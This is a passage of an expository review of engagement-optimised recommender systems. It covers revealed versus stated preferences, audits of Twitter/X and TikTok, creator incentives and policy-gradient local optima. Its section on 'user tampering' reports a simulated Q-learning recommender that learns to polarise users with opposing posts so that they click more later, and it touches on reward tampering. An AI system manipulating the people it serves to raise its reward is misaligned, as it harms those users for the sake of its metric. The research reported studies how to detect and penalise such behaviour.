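Companies often defend engagement by saying that people wouldn't use a feed so much if they didn't like it. Economists call this inference from behaviour *revealed preference*. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a model in which this inference fails even though the platform's only aim is to make users happy. They compare the user to a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. A kind host refills the bowl, but the guest would rather the host took it away.

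The model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's wishes as what the user really wants. The user sees one item after another. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user automatically goes on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability $q$. For each item they view, the user gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness" and $q$ its "span".

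A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts while the reflective self still wants more. It has an average length of $1/(1-q)$ items, each with a net value of $\bar v - W$. In the second phase, the reflective self is done but the impulsive self keeps going, for an average of $p/(1-p)$ items that each cost $W$ and give nothing back. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected value $S$ are

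$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The reflective self can foresee this, so the user stays away when $\mathbb{E}[S]$ would be negative. The platform measures $T$ but not $S$. The table shows invented cases with $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
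| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will tolerate | 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A user who views ten items per visit may be getting twice the original value or none. A team that measures only visit length can't tell which. If the team keeps making the feed more moreish, its metric rises until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero value.

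Moreish content can also be better. Suppose raising $p$ raises $\bar v$ by the same amount. From the same starting point, the user's value climbs from 5 to about 6.5 when $p$ reaches 0.55 and visits average 6.2 items. But engagement keeps growing until $p$ is about 0.9, when visits average 14.5 items and the user's value is back to zero. The user's value rises and falls as in the previous section, but here the platform's only resource limit is the user's time.

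Among other simplifications, the model assumes that items don't get worse as the user scrolls down and that the reflective self never misjudges how long it will stay. In reality, users have different breaking points, so they would leave gradually, and a company that tracked return visits as well as session length would get some warning. The most contestable assumption is that the reflective self is always right, since someone who plans to watch documentaries but watches cartoons instead may have planned badly.

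The model allows for cases where engagement is a good guide to value. In a poster on the same work, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one. They also prove that, for some collections of content, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value. They compare this content to salad, which a host can safely refill.

### When people choose well and the score still fails

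Ranking by engagement can go wrong even when users aren't impulsive. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick whatever is best for them. The problem is that engagement records whether they chose an item, not how much they valued it.

At each step the system recommends two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have the same average value for everyone. Niche items have a high average value for a small fraction $p$ of users and a slightly negative one for the rest. (This $p$ is unrelated to moreishness.) The value of each item also varies randomly around its average. At first the system has no information about which users value niche items highly.

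Suppose popular items have an average value of 1. One user in a thousand values niche items at 999, and everyone else values them at −1. Under the model's formulas, ordinary users choose something 84% of the time when both items are popular, but only 76% of the time when one is niche. The enthusiast goes from 84% to almost 100%. A system that counts choices therefore loses about 9 percentage points on 999 users and gains about 16 on one, so showing a niche item looks like a bad idea. But the enthusiast's gain in value adds about 1 to the average value per step across all thousand users, while the ordinary users' losses subtract less than half of that.

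Besbes and colleagues prove that when enthusiasts are rare enough, never recommending a niche item maximises engagement. They compare this policy with PEAR, a simple rule that starts by recommending one popular item and one niche item. After each choice, PEAR updates the probability that the user is an enthusiast. If this probability falls below its starting value, PEAR switches to recommending only popular items.

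PEAR loses little engagement because users quickly show whether they are enthusiasts. An enthusiast almost always picks the niche item, so a single refusal is enough to rule a user out as one. About 91% of ordinary users refuse the niche item at the first step and never see one again. Many of them still choose something, because they also have a popular item to choose each time.

The table gives Besbes and colleagues' comparison of PEAR with the popular-only policy. The discount factor $\delta$ works as $\gamma$ did earlier, so when $\delta = 0$ only the first step counts.

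| $\delta$ | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

These numbers depend on the unusual assumption that the rarer enthusiasts are, the more each one values niche items, so that their average contribution stays the same. The table shows the limit as the share of enthusiasts approaches zero. If one user in a thousand valued niche items at 10 instead of 999, the same formulas would give a gain of only about 0.2% at $\delta = 0.99$. The 53% is also an average over all users, almost none of whom gain anything.

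The conflict between engagement and value can also disappear. If enthusiasts are one in a hundred and value niche items at 99, then at $\delta = 0.99$ PEAR gets slightly more engagement than the popular-only policy, because the enthusiasts' extra choices eventually make up for the engagement lost in finding them. A platform that ignored them would then be considering engagement over too short a period, and it could fix this by considering engagement over a longer one.

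Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the system doesn't know how much people value either type. A simpler rule recommends a mix for a fixed period and then recommends only the type the user chose more often. When few enough users like niche content, this rule also produces a large gain in value for a small loss in engagement. The simulations leave out users who get bored or who have the inconsistent preferences that Kleinberg and colleagues model.

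### What Twitter users said they wanted

The two models show how engagement could mislead a platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether it did in an audit of Twitter's feed in February 2023, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 American Twitter users, some of whom took part more than once. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then asked about every tweet, in random order, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

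This design separates the algorithm's effect from people's choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see anger in both feeds, so only the difference between the feeds is attributed to the algorithm. The researchers also registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

The table gives some of the main differences. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers varied in the chronological feed.

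| Measure | Algorithm's feed compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility expressed by authors towards the political side they oppose | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the political side the reader opposes | −0.17 |
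| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The algorithm did slightly better than chronological order overall, but clearly worse on politics. Engagement therefore seems to be a proxy for what people want that works tolerably for most posts and badly for political ones. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own experiments, in which the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform than the chronological one did. The extra time may well have reflected interest in some tweets and irritation at others.

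The audit doesn't show which of the four errors was responsible. The reply weight that Twitter published a month later is an obvious candidate, since insults attract replies, but the study didn't vary the weights.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The re-ranked feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore suit them better without much benefit to people they disagree with. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell considerably and readers didn't see more tweets from their own side.

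The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study compared feeds at a single moment, so it couldn't measure how years of ranking had already changed what people posted and whom they followed. Participants also answered questions about twenty tweets in a row, which isn't much like scrolling.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's feed with people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. They surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and checked the answers against the posts in their feeds. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to get into the ranked feed than posts in line with them. This fits the pattern in Milli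 and colleagues' audit, though people sometimes want to read things that conflict with their values. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says feeds shouldn't offer only content people agree with.

### Feeds built by young adults

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 built news feeds by hand. The participants' feeds were less similar to an engagement-ranked feed than randomly ordered feeds were.

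The young adults' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than random feeds did, which means that the young adults tended to push the most engaging posts down or leave them out. If they had cared about something unrelated to engagement, the overlap would have been about the same as for random feeds. They chose far more trustworthy sources for the top of the feed, and their feeds had about as much political variety as the engagement feed.

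Kim and colleagues selected participants who already had a gap between what they did and what they said they wanted, so the study can't show how common such gaps are. In a survey beforehand, each person scrolled through eight posts for a minute, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted each type in an ideal feed. People qualified if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that type at most one coin. The researchers excluded four people who showed no such gap.

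Each participant built a feed for a fictional person, such as a 24-year-old activist, rather than for themselves, after describing the values that should guide it. Kim and colleagues did this to stop people from trying to look good, but it means the result measures what young adults think a feed *should* contain. The engagement feed was also crude, because it ranked the same 15 posts by their total engagement on Facebook, with no personalisation. The researchers had chosen the posts to include both reliable and unreliable sources, and a different set might have given a smaller gap.

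*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people set the values for their own feeds and found that the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones.

### What engagement has going for it

The clearest advantage of engagement data is that platforms have so much of it. Milli and colleagues note that platforms observe survey answers and clicks on buttons like "Show Less" far less often than ordinary engagement, which makes these signals harder to predict. For their own audit, they paid $10 for each completed survey of about twenty tweets, or roughly 50 cents a tweet. No platform could pay that for billions of posts, so even a feed designed around what people say they want would have to predict most of their answers from behaviour.

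The evidence that engagement often tracks value is weaker, but it includes the small overall preference for Twitter's ranked feed and the extra happiness that readers reported. Another 2023 study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that the algorithm cut the exposure of tweets with no likes by about 88%. That would be useful if those tweets were mostly dull. But the researchers counted likes weeks after publication, and tweets that few people saw had little chance to get any.

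Stated preferences are also a biased proxy for the true objective. Economists have traditionally preferred to study behaviour, because survey answers may not predict what people do and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear.

The claim that engagement is hard to fake at scale has the least support here. X's score makes one simple attack, mass reporting, less effective because it uses each viewer's predicted response and doesn't subtract a fixed penalty for every report. A thousand coordinated reports therefore don't lower a post's score directly, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that they could still affect the model's training or X's moderation. Even if platforms could detect every fake account, a post could still collect replies by provoking real people.

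Besbes and colleagues' model offers a different defence of engagement, as data rather than as the objective. PEAR identifies enthusiasts from the items people choose, without measuring how much anyone values an item. The popular-only policy tries to maximise those same choices. PEAR, however, is built on the assumption that some people might value niche items enormously, and it accepts losing a few clicks to find those people.

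## How rankings change users and creators

In the two models of misleading engagement in the previous section, users' tastes stay the same no matter what the feed shows them. Real feeds can change what people enjoy and what other people post. A policy that suits today's users and posts may work badly once both have adapted to it.

### Predicting one click or planning many

A click predictor has a discount factor $\gamma$ of zero, so it shows the post that the user is most likely to click now. This may still change the user. Someone who sees football clips every day may become a fan, but the predictor doesn't choose clips for that effect. A planner with $\gamma$ close to 1 chooses posts for their effect on total clicks over many visits, so it can gain clicks by showing posts that change what the user clicks later.

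X's weighted score is a prediction, since it adds up the likely responses to one post at a time. Systems that plan usually use *reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy by trial and error to maximise reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to adopt reinforcement learning.

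A planner can gain clicks in two ways that have little to do with serving people better. It can make users easier to please, for instance by turning a casual football viewer into someone who clicks on anything about one club. It can also make them more predictable, because predictions are less likely to be wrong for a person with one strong interest than for a person with ten mild ones.

In both cases, a recommendation changes the user's interests, which alters how the user responds to later recommendations, and those responses bring in reward. Designers intend the system to earn reward when the user likes a recommendation and clicks on it without being changed by it.

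Click records don't directly reveal a user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends are in the photos. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. So a system can affect users' interests, and benefit from doing so, without ever measuring them.

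The distinction between predictors and planners is also not sharp. If a team runs several click predictors for months and keeps whichever got the most clicks, it may be selecting for changes in users that lead to more clicks, even though no predictor plans ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of hidden incentive in training that runs many models side by side and copies the more successful ones.

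### A planner that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for when a recommender changes a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. They built a small simulation to test whether a standard learning algorithm would do this.

In each run, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one simulated user. Each action shows a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and a click earns a reward of 1. The state is six running totals, the number of posts shown and the number clicked for each source. The recommender has no access to the user's click probabilities. For a "strong left" user, these start at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for the others. For a "centrist", they start at 40% for centrist posts and 20% for the others.

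Tampering is possible because seeing a right-wing post makes a left-wing user more likely, on average, to click on left-wing posts from then on, up to a limit of 75%. The reverse is true for right-wing users, and centrists don't change. This rule is loosely based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

An example with an invented figure shows why a planner would exploit this. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1, and the recommender shows all its right-wing posts first.

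| Right-wing posts shown first | Later chance of a click on a left-wing post | Expected clicks in 30 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 12.0 |
| 1 | 44% | 12.9 |
| 4 | 59% | 15.6 |
| 7 | 75% | 18.0 |
| 10 | 75% | 16.0 |

Showing the first right-wing post immediately reduces clicks by 0.3, so a click predictor with accurate information about the user's tastes would never show it. But showing that post increases clicks by 0.9 over the whole run.

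Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with *Q-learning*, which estimates the total future reward from each action in each state and updates those estimates from experience. They used the simple version because, unlike the neural-network version common in industry, it provably converges to the best policy.

With left-wing users, the trained policy spent roughly the first quarter of the run showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it had. For the next quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists mostly what they already liked. The same phases appeared with four users who weren't in the training set, and repeated training produced much the same policy.

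This shows that an algorithm can find and use a way of changing people if one exists, but not that one exists, because the researchers wrote the polarisation into the simulated users. The simulated users also can't leave, whereas real people who get a run of posts they dislike might close the app, which would make the strategy much less effective.

Tampering wasn't clearly necessary for a high reward. A simpler rule earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the run and then sticking with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that policies without tampering can do about as well. But the simpler rule's ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so it also polarises users, though it isn't designed to.

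### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

Researchers had already proposed fixes for *reward tampering*, in which a system changes how its own reward is calculated so that the same outcome scores higher. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is a different problem, even though the user's response determines whether a recommendation earns a reward. The reward function stays the same, with one click always worth one point. Tampering changes how likely the user, who is part of the environment, is to click.

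The difference matters because several of the fixes assume that the hidden quantity at risk does not directly affect the next recorded state. In a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's interests and the recorded state is the user's behaviour. The assumption fails there because the system can learn about interests from behaviour only if interests affect behaviour.

Another fix, which doesn't need this assumption, is to model the user's preferences and reward the system for the engagement that this model predicts, whatever the user actually does. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's preferences. But preferences also change for other reasons. If someone becomes interested in politics after an election, a system that relies on the old model will keep showing them very little political content. Updating the model from the user's clicks would solve that problem, but it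 would also reward the system for changing the user's preferences again.

### Which changes are acceptable

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues propose checking how a recommender would change users' preferences before launching it. They train a model on past interactions to predict the shifts a new policy would cause. They then compare these with a set of "safe" shifts, such as those that would happen without the system's interference, and penalise the policy when the two differ too much. In their simulations, the penalty prevented manipulative behaviour while the recommender still generated engagement.

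The method depends on someone deciding which shifts are safe. Every recommender shifts preferences, including a random or chronological one, so no feed could meet a standard of "no change". People wouldn't want it to, either. A listener who discovers jazz through a streaming service becomes easier to please, and would probably be glad of the change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans' formal test doesn't distinguish harmful influence on users' preferences from harmless influence. Under the test, a policy exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't change preferences. Suppose a video site shows beginners simple chess lessons because people who learn the game later watch hours of tournaments. The site would fail the test, as the polarising recommender does.

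Comparing shifts with what would happen naturally is more permissive, but that baseline is hard to determine for someone who gets nearly all their news from feeds. Designers could ask users whether they approve of the change, but users would be answering after they had changed, and a strongly polarised reader may be happy with the result. Asking beforehand doesn't settle the matter either, since few people would request an interest they've never encountered. So a designer can estimate a preference shift accurately and still not know whether to penalise it.

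### Harm from a feed with no harmful items

A feed can influence harm without showing anything harmful. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a user who either picks one of the recommended items or ignores them and finds something elsewhere. The feed contains no harmful items, but the outside world does. The designers want clicks and also want to prevent harm, so they maximise

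$$f = p_{\text{click}} - \lambda\,p_{\text{harm}}, \qquad p_{\text{harm}} = (1 - p_{\text{click}})\,h,$$

where $h$ is the share of outside choices that are harmful and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for harm.

If tastes never change, $h$ is a fixed number and harm happens only when users look elsewhere, so the feed with the most clicks also has the least harm. Chee and colleagues prove that showing users whatever they like best is then optimal for every value of $\lambda$, which means a larger harm penalty would not change the feed.

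In the fuller model, users' tastes move towards whatever they consume. An ordinary thriller might be harmless in itself but gradually increase someone's appetite for extremely violent films. The invented example in the table keeps click rates constant for simplicity.

| User's tastes | Feed shows | Harmful share of outside choices | Clicks | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Thrillers | 20% | 80% | 4% |
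| At the start | Comedies | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| After months of thrillers | Thrillers | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| After months of thrillers | Comedies | 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| After months of comedies | Comedies | 10% | 75% | 2.5% |

One natural search method is *alternating optimisation*, which improves one thing while holding another fixed, then swaps them. Here it would find the best feed for the user's current tastes, work out where tastes settle under that feed, find the best feed for those new tastes, and repeat. It picks thrillers first because they get more clicks and cause less harm than comedies. This is still true after the user has watched thrillers for months, so the search stops. It never finds the comedy feed, which would eventually cause a quarter of the harm but get five fewer clicks per hundred recommendations.

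Chee and colleagues prove that the score this method reaches can fall arbitrarily far below the best possible score. The gap can't exceed $1 + \lambda$, though, so it can be very large only if the harm penalty $\lambda$ is too. The objective already includes harm, so the failure comes from the search. The method may not even reach a local optimum, since a small shift towards comedies might improve the score if the search accounted for the resulting change in the user's tastes.

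Their alternative calculates how each small change in the policy would affect both the user's choices and the tastes that eventually result, then adjusts the policy in the direction that most improves the score. They compared the methods using film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. For action films, their method led to clicks 81% of the time and harm 5.5% of the time, compared with 77% and 7.0% for alternating optimisation. For fantasy films, both methods had the same rate of harm, and alternating optimisation got slightly more clicks.

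The ratings set only the users' starting tastes, and the model's rules produced every later change, so the comparison is still a simulation. A film counts as harmful if the parental guide on the film website IMDb rates it "severe" for anything from violence to profanity, although plenty of adults watch such films without harm. The model also assumes the platform filters out all harmful items, so in the model, keeping users on the platform always protects them.

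In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulate a user whose loneliness drifts over time. Repeated short-term comfort from the system adds to a separate measure of accumulated harm. The researchers trained some systems to maximise engagement and others to maximise long-term well-being. The engagement-trained systems favoured immediate relief and did not improve the underlying loneliness.

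That result follows fairly directly from the simulation's design, which assumes that repeated comfort does harm. It illustrates that an engagement reward gives a system no incentive to avoid such harm, but it can't show how often comfort makes real people lonelier. Rewarding well-being is also far easier in a simulation, where a program can look up how lonely someone is.

### How creators respond to the ranking

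Rankings also affect what creators post. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete to have their posts recommended. Each creator makes one post and decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as sensational headlines. Both raise engagement. Tricks do so with less effort than quality, but they make the post worse for users instead of better.

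In the simplest version, a post with quality $x$ and tricks $y$ has

$$\text{engagement} = x + y, \qquad \text{cost} = x + cy, \qquad \text{value to the user} = x - \frac{y}{t} + a.$$

Here $c < 1$ is the cost of tricks relative to quality, $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks, and $a$ is the value of a post that took no effort. The platform recommends the most engaging post that the user would accept, meaning one with a value of at least zero. The creator of that post earns 1, and every creator bears the cost of their own post.

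Suppose tricks cost a tenth as much as quality, every user has a tolerance of 5, and an effortless post is worth 1.

| Post | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Cost | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All effort on quality | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Tricks up to the user's limit | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| More tricks, offset by quality | 0.2 | 6 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

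A creator who spends 0.8 entirely on quality loses to one who spends most of the same amount on tricks. Creators invest in quality only to keep users from rejecting a post because of its tricks. The posts with the most tricks therefore also tend to have the highest quality.

If the platform recommends at random among acceptable posts, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances of being recommended, so no creator makes any effort and the user gets a value of 1. With two creators, the formulas give the user an average value of about 0.08 under engagement ranking. Ranking by quality alone would give about 1.67, but Immorlica and colleagues note that a platform can't always observe quality.

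In this version of the model, engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random ranking whenever all users are equally tolerant of tricks and an effortless post is worth something to them. If an effortless post is worth nothing, users get zero value from either ranking. If tolerance varies, engagement ranking can do better than random, because tolerant users benefit from the quality that creators add to satisfy less tolerant ones. The random feed in this comparison excludes posts the user would reject, so it is better than a truly random feed.

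Making tricks harder can lower the average quality of what people consume. In the example, average quality would be about 0.67 if tricks took no effort, but it is about 0.14 when they take a tenth as much effort as quality, because creators use fewer tricks and need less quality to offset them. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might therefore raise quality by being more open about their ranking metric, which would make it easier to game. In the example, though, making tricks effortless would lower users' average value from 0.08 to zero, because the extra tricks would cancel out the extra quality.

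Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. It picks the most engaging of the posts that exist, but ranking by quality may lead creators to make posts that people engage with more. Immorlica and colleagues show this for a case in which there are many kinds of user and tricks take creators no effort.

They tested whether tricks and quality go together using tweets from Milli and colleagues' audit, with the author's anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was essentially zero. Likes are a poor measure of quality, since angry tweets may attract them by being angry. The data fit the model, but they would also fit if anger attracted likes and nobody invested in quality.

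### The case against TikTok's feed

In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of harming users through this sort of feedback. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* alleges a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission says this can damage mental health when the content is about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image. It alleges that the effect violates the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

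Investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Officials said such videos could seem harmless individually but do damage through repetition (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). A filter that checks one video at a time would miss that damage.

The Commission also alleges that TikTok failed to assess the risk properly and that its safeguards don't work. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on those requests and suggests it stop using viewing time as a signal.

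A click predictor could produce the same loop without planning, just by updating its estimate of a user's interests, because each video watched to the end is evidence for showing another like it. The allegation therefore differs from user tampering, in which the system increases its reward by changing the user.

These findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, the company called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how the platform works. In February 2026, the Commission had already objected to features such as infinite scroll and autoplay (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*),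 and a July finding concerned minors' accounts.

Outsiders can't yet judge the evidence well. Martin reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists and obtained internal documents, but that officials are keeping their testing methods secret so platforms can't game them. It is also harder to show that repetition made someone ill than to show that a feed repeats a theme, because people who already feel low may seek out sad videos.

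Several studies of YouTube have found weak rabbit-hole effects or none. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group of people, most of whom already held resentful views about race and gender. They often subscribed to these channels or arrived through links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who didn't subscribe to them. The researchers note that YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019, so earlier users may have had a different experience.

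Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the algorithm's influence from the user's by running automated accounts that copied real people's viewing histories. Some accounts kept copying the person, while others switched to following only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content. Liu and colleagues (2025) slanted the recommendations shown to nearly 9,000 people on a YouTube-like site and found only limited effects on their political attitudes, at least in the short term.

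All three studies concern politics, so they are stronger evidence against the general claim that recommenders radicalise people than against the Commission's case. Asked about radicalisation, an official said the investigation had focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there, according to *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság.

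Martin cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The experiment is troubling, but comparing those users with everyone else would show whether reducing the repetition made people better off. TikTok may therefore already have better evidence on this question than any outside study could produce.

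## How a learning algorithm settles on a poor policy

In the example of thrillers and comedies, the search missed the better feed even though its objective already counted harm. Standard methods for training a policy can fail in the same way, even when the reward is exactly right and the computer makes no errors. They may stop at a bad policy or take impractically long to leave it.

### What a policy gradient measures

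A common policy gradient method improves its policy by adjusting, in small steps, a number $\theta(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. It turns these numbers into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which makes an action's probability proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient as

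$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;A(s,a).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in state $s$, with later visits counting less, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ there. The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the extra total reward the system would get by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to its current policy. Training therefore does little or nothing to make a good action more likely if the policy rarely reaches the state, rarely tries the action there, or would gain nothing from trying it just once.

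The method still eventually finds the best policy if the policy is unrestricted and the starting states are varied enough. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that under these conditions, problems with finitely many states and actions have no suboptimal stopping points. Mei and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps, the softmax version falls short of the best policy by at most a constant divided by $t$, though the constant depends on the problem and the starting policy and can be enormous.

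### A better policy that small steps can't reach

Bhandari and Russo also give a tiny example in which the guarantee fails, and DeWeese and Qu use it to explain why. A system is in a left or right state, and at each step it goes left or right. The cost is 1 for staying left, 0 for staying right, and 2 for switching in either direction. The discount factor is 0.8. The policy gets no information about the current state, so its only adjustable parameter is the probability $\theta$ of going right.

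Starting from the left state, always going left costs $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots = 5$. Always going right costs only 2, for the single switch. But at the always-left policy, the gradient measures the effect of going right once and then returning to the old policy. That means paying 2 to switch, 2 to switch back at the next step, and then 1 per step:

$$2 + 0.8 \times 2 + 0.64 \times 5 = 6.8.$$

This is worse than 5, so the gradient favours staying left.

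In DeWeese and Qu's version, 60% of runs start on the left and 40% on the right, so the average cost is $5.4 + 7.8\theta - 12\theta^2$.

| Probability of going right | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.40 |
| 0.1 | 6.06 |
| 0.325 | 6.67 |
| 0.65 | 5.40 |
| 0.8 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 1.20 |

If the policy starts out going right less than 32.5% of the time, training moves it towards always going left. It would have to go right more than 65% of the time to do better than always going left.

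DeWeese and Qu attribute the failure to the policy making a separate random choice at each step. If it goes right 1% of the time, the chance that it goes right on two given steps is one in 10,000. Going right increases the reward only if the system stays there, and near $\theta = 0$ long stays are so rare that they have no effect on the gradient. The single gardening article in the opening example of feeds A, B and C failed for a similar reason, because users needed to see several such posts before any of them helped.

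The allowed policies included the always-right policy, so including the best policy isn't enough to rule out bad stopping points. Bhandari and Russo show that, under some further conditions, there are no bad stopping points if the allowed policies are *closed under policy improvement*. Policy improvement changes a policy by picking, in each state, the action that would be best if the old policy resumed afterwards. The allowed policies are closed under this step if improving any one of them always gives another allowed policy.

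Always going left fails this check. The best single action in the left state is still left, but in the right state it is right, which costs 4.8 instead of 6. The improved policy is to stay in the current state, which requires knowing what that state is. A policy with that information could adopt this rule and then improve again, because one switch from the left state would now lead to a state where staying costs nothing. The restricted policy can't adopt the intermediate rule.

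Many restrictions are harmless. Bhandari and Russo show that the closure condition holds for some classic problems with simple policies, such as a threshold rule for deciding when to stop.

### Trying a change for longer

DeWeese and Qu propose a *k-step policy gradient*, which changes how the policy randomises during training. The system draws a complete rule, such as "always go right", and follows it for $k$ steps before drawing again, rather than choosing left or right afresh at each step. The gradient then measures the effect of a deviation that lasts $k$ steps.

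Starting from the left state, going right for $k$ steps and then always left has a cost of $2 + 6 \times 0.8^k$. The 2 is the cost of the first switch, and the 6 is the cost of the old policy starting from the right state.

| Steps spent going right | Cost from the left state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.80 |
| 2 | 5.84 |
| 3 | 5.07 |
| 4 | 4.46 |
| 10 | 2.64 |

At $k = 4$, the deviation's cost first falls below the old policy's cost of 5. DeWeese and Qu's simulation escapes earlier, at $k = 3$, because 40% of its runs start in the right state, where going right helps immediately.

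They prove that wherever a k-step search settles, the rules it draws cost on average no more than

$$\frac{8\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g_{\max}$$

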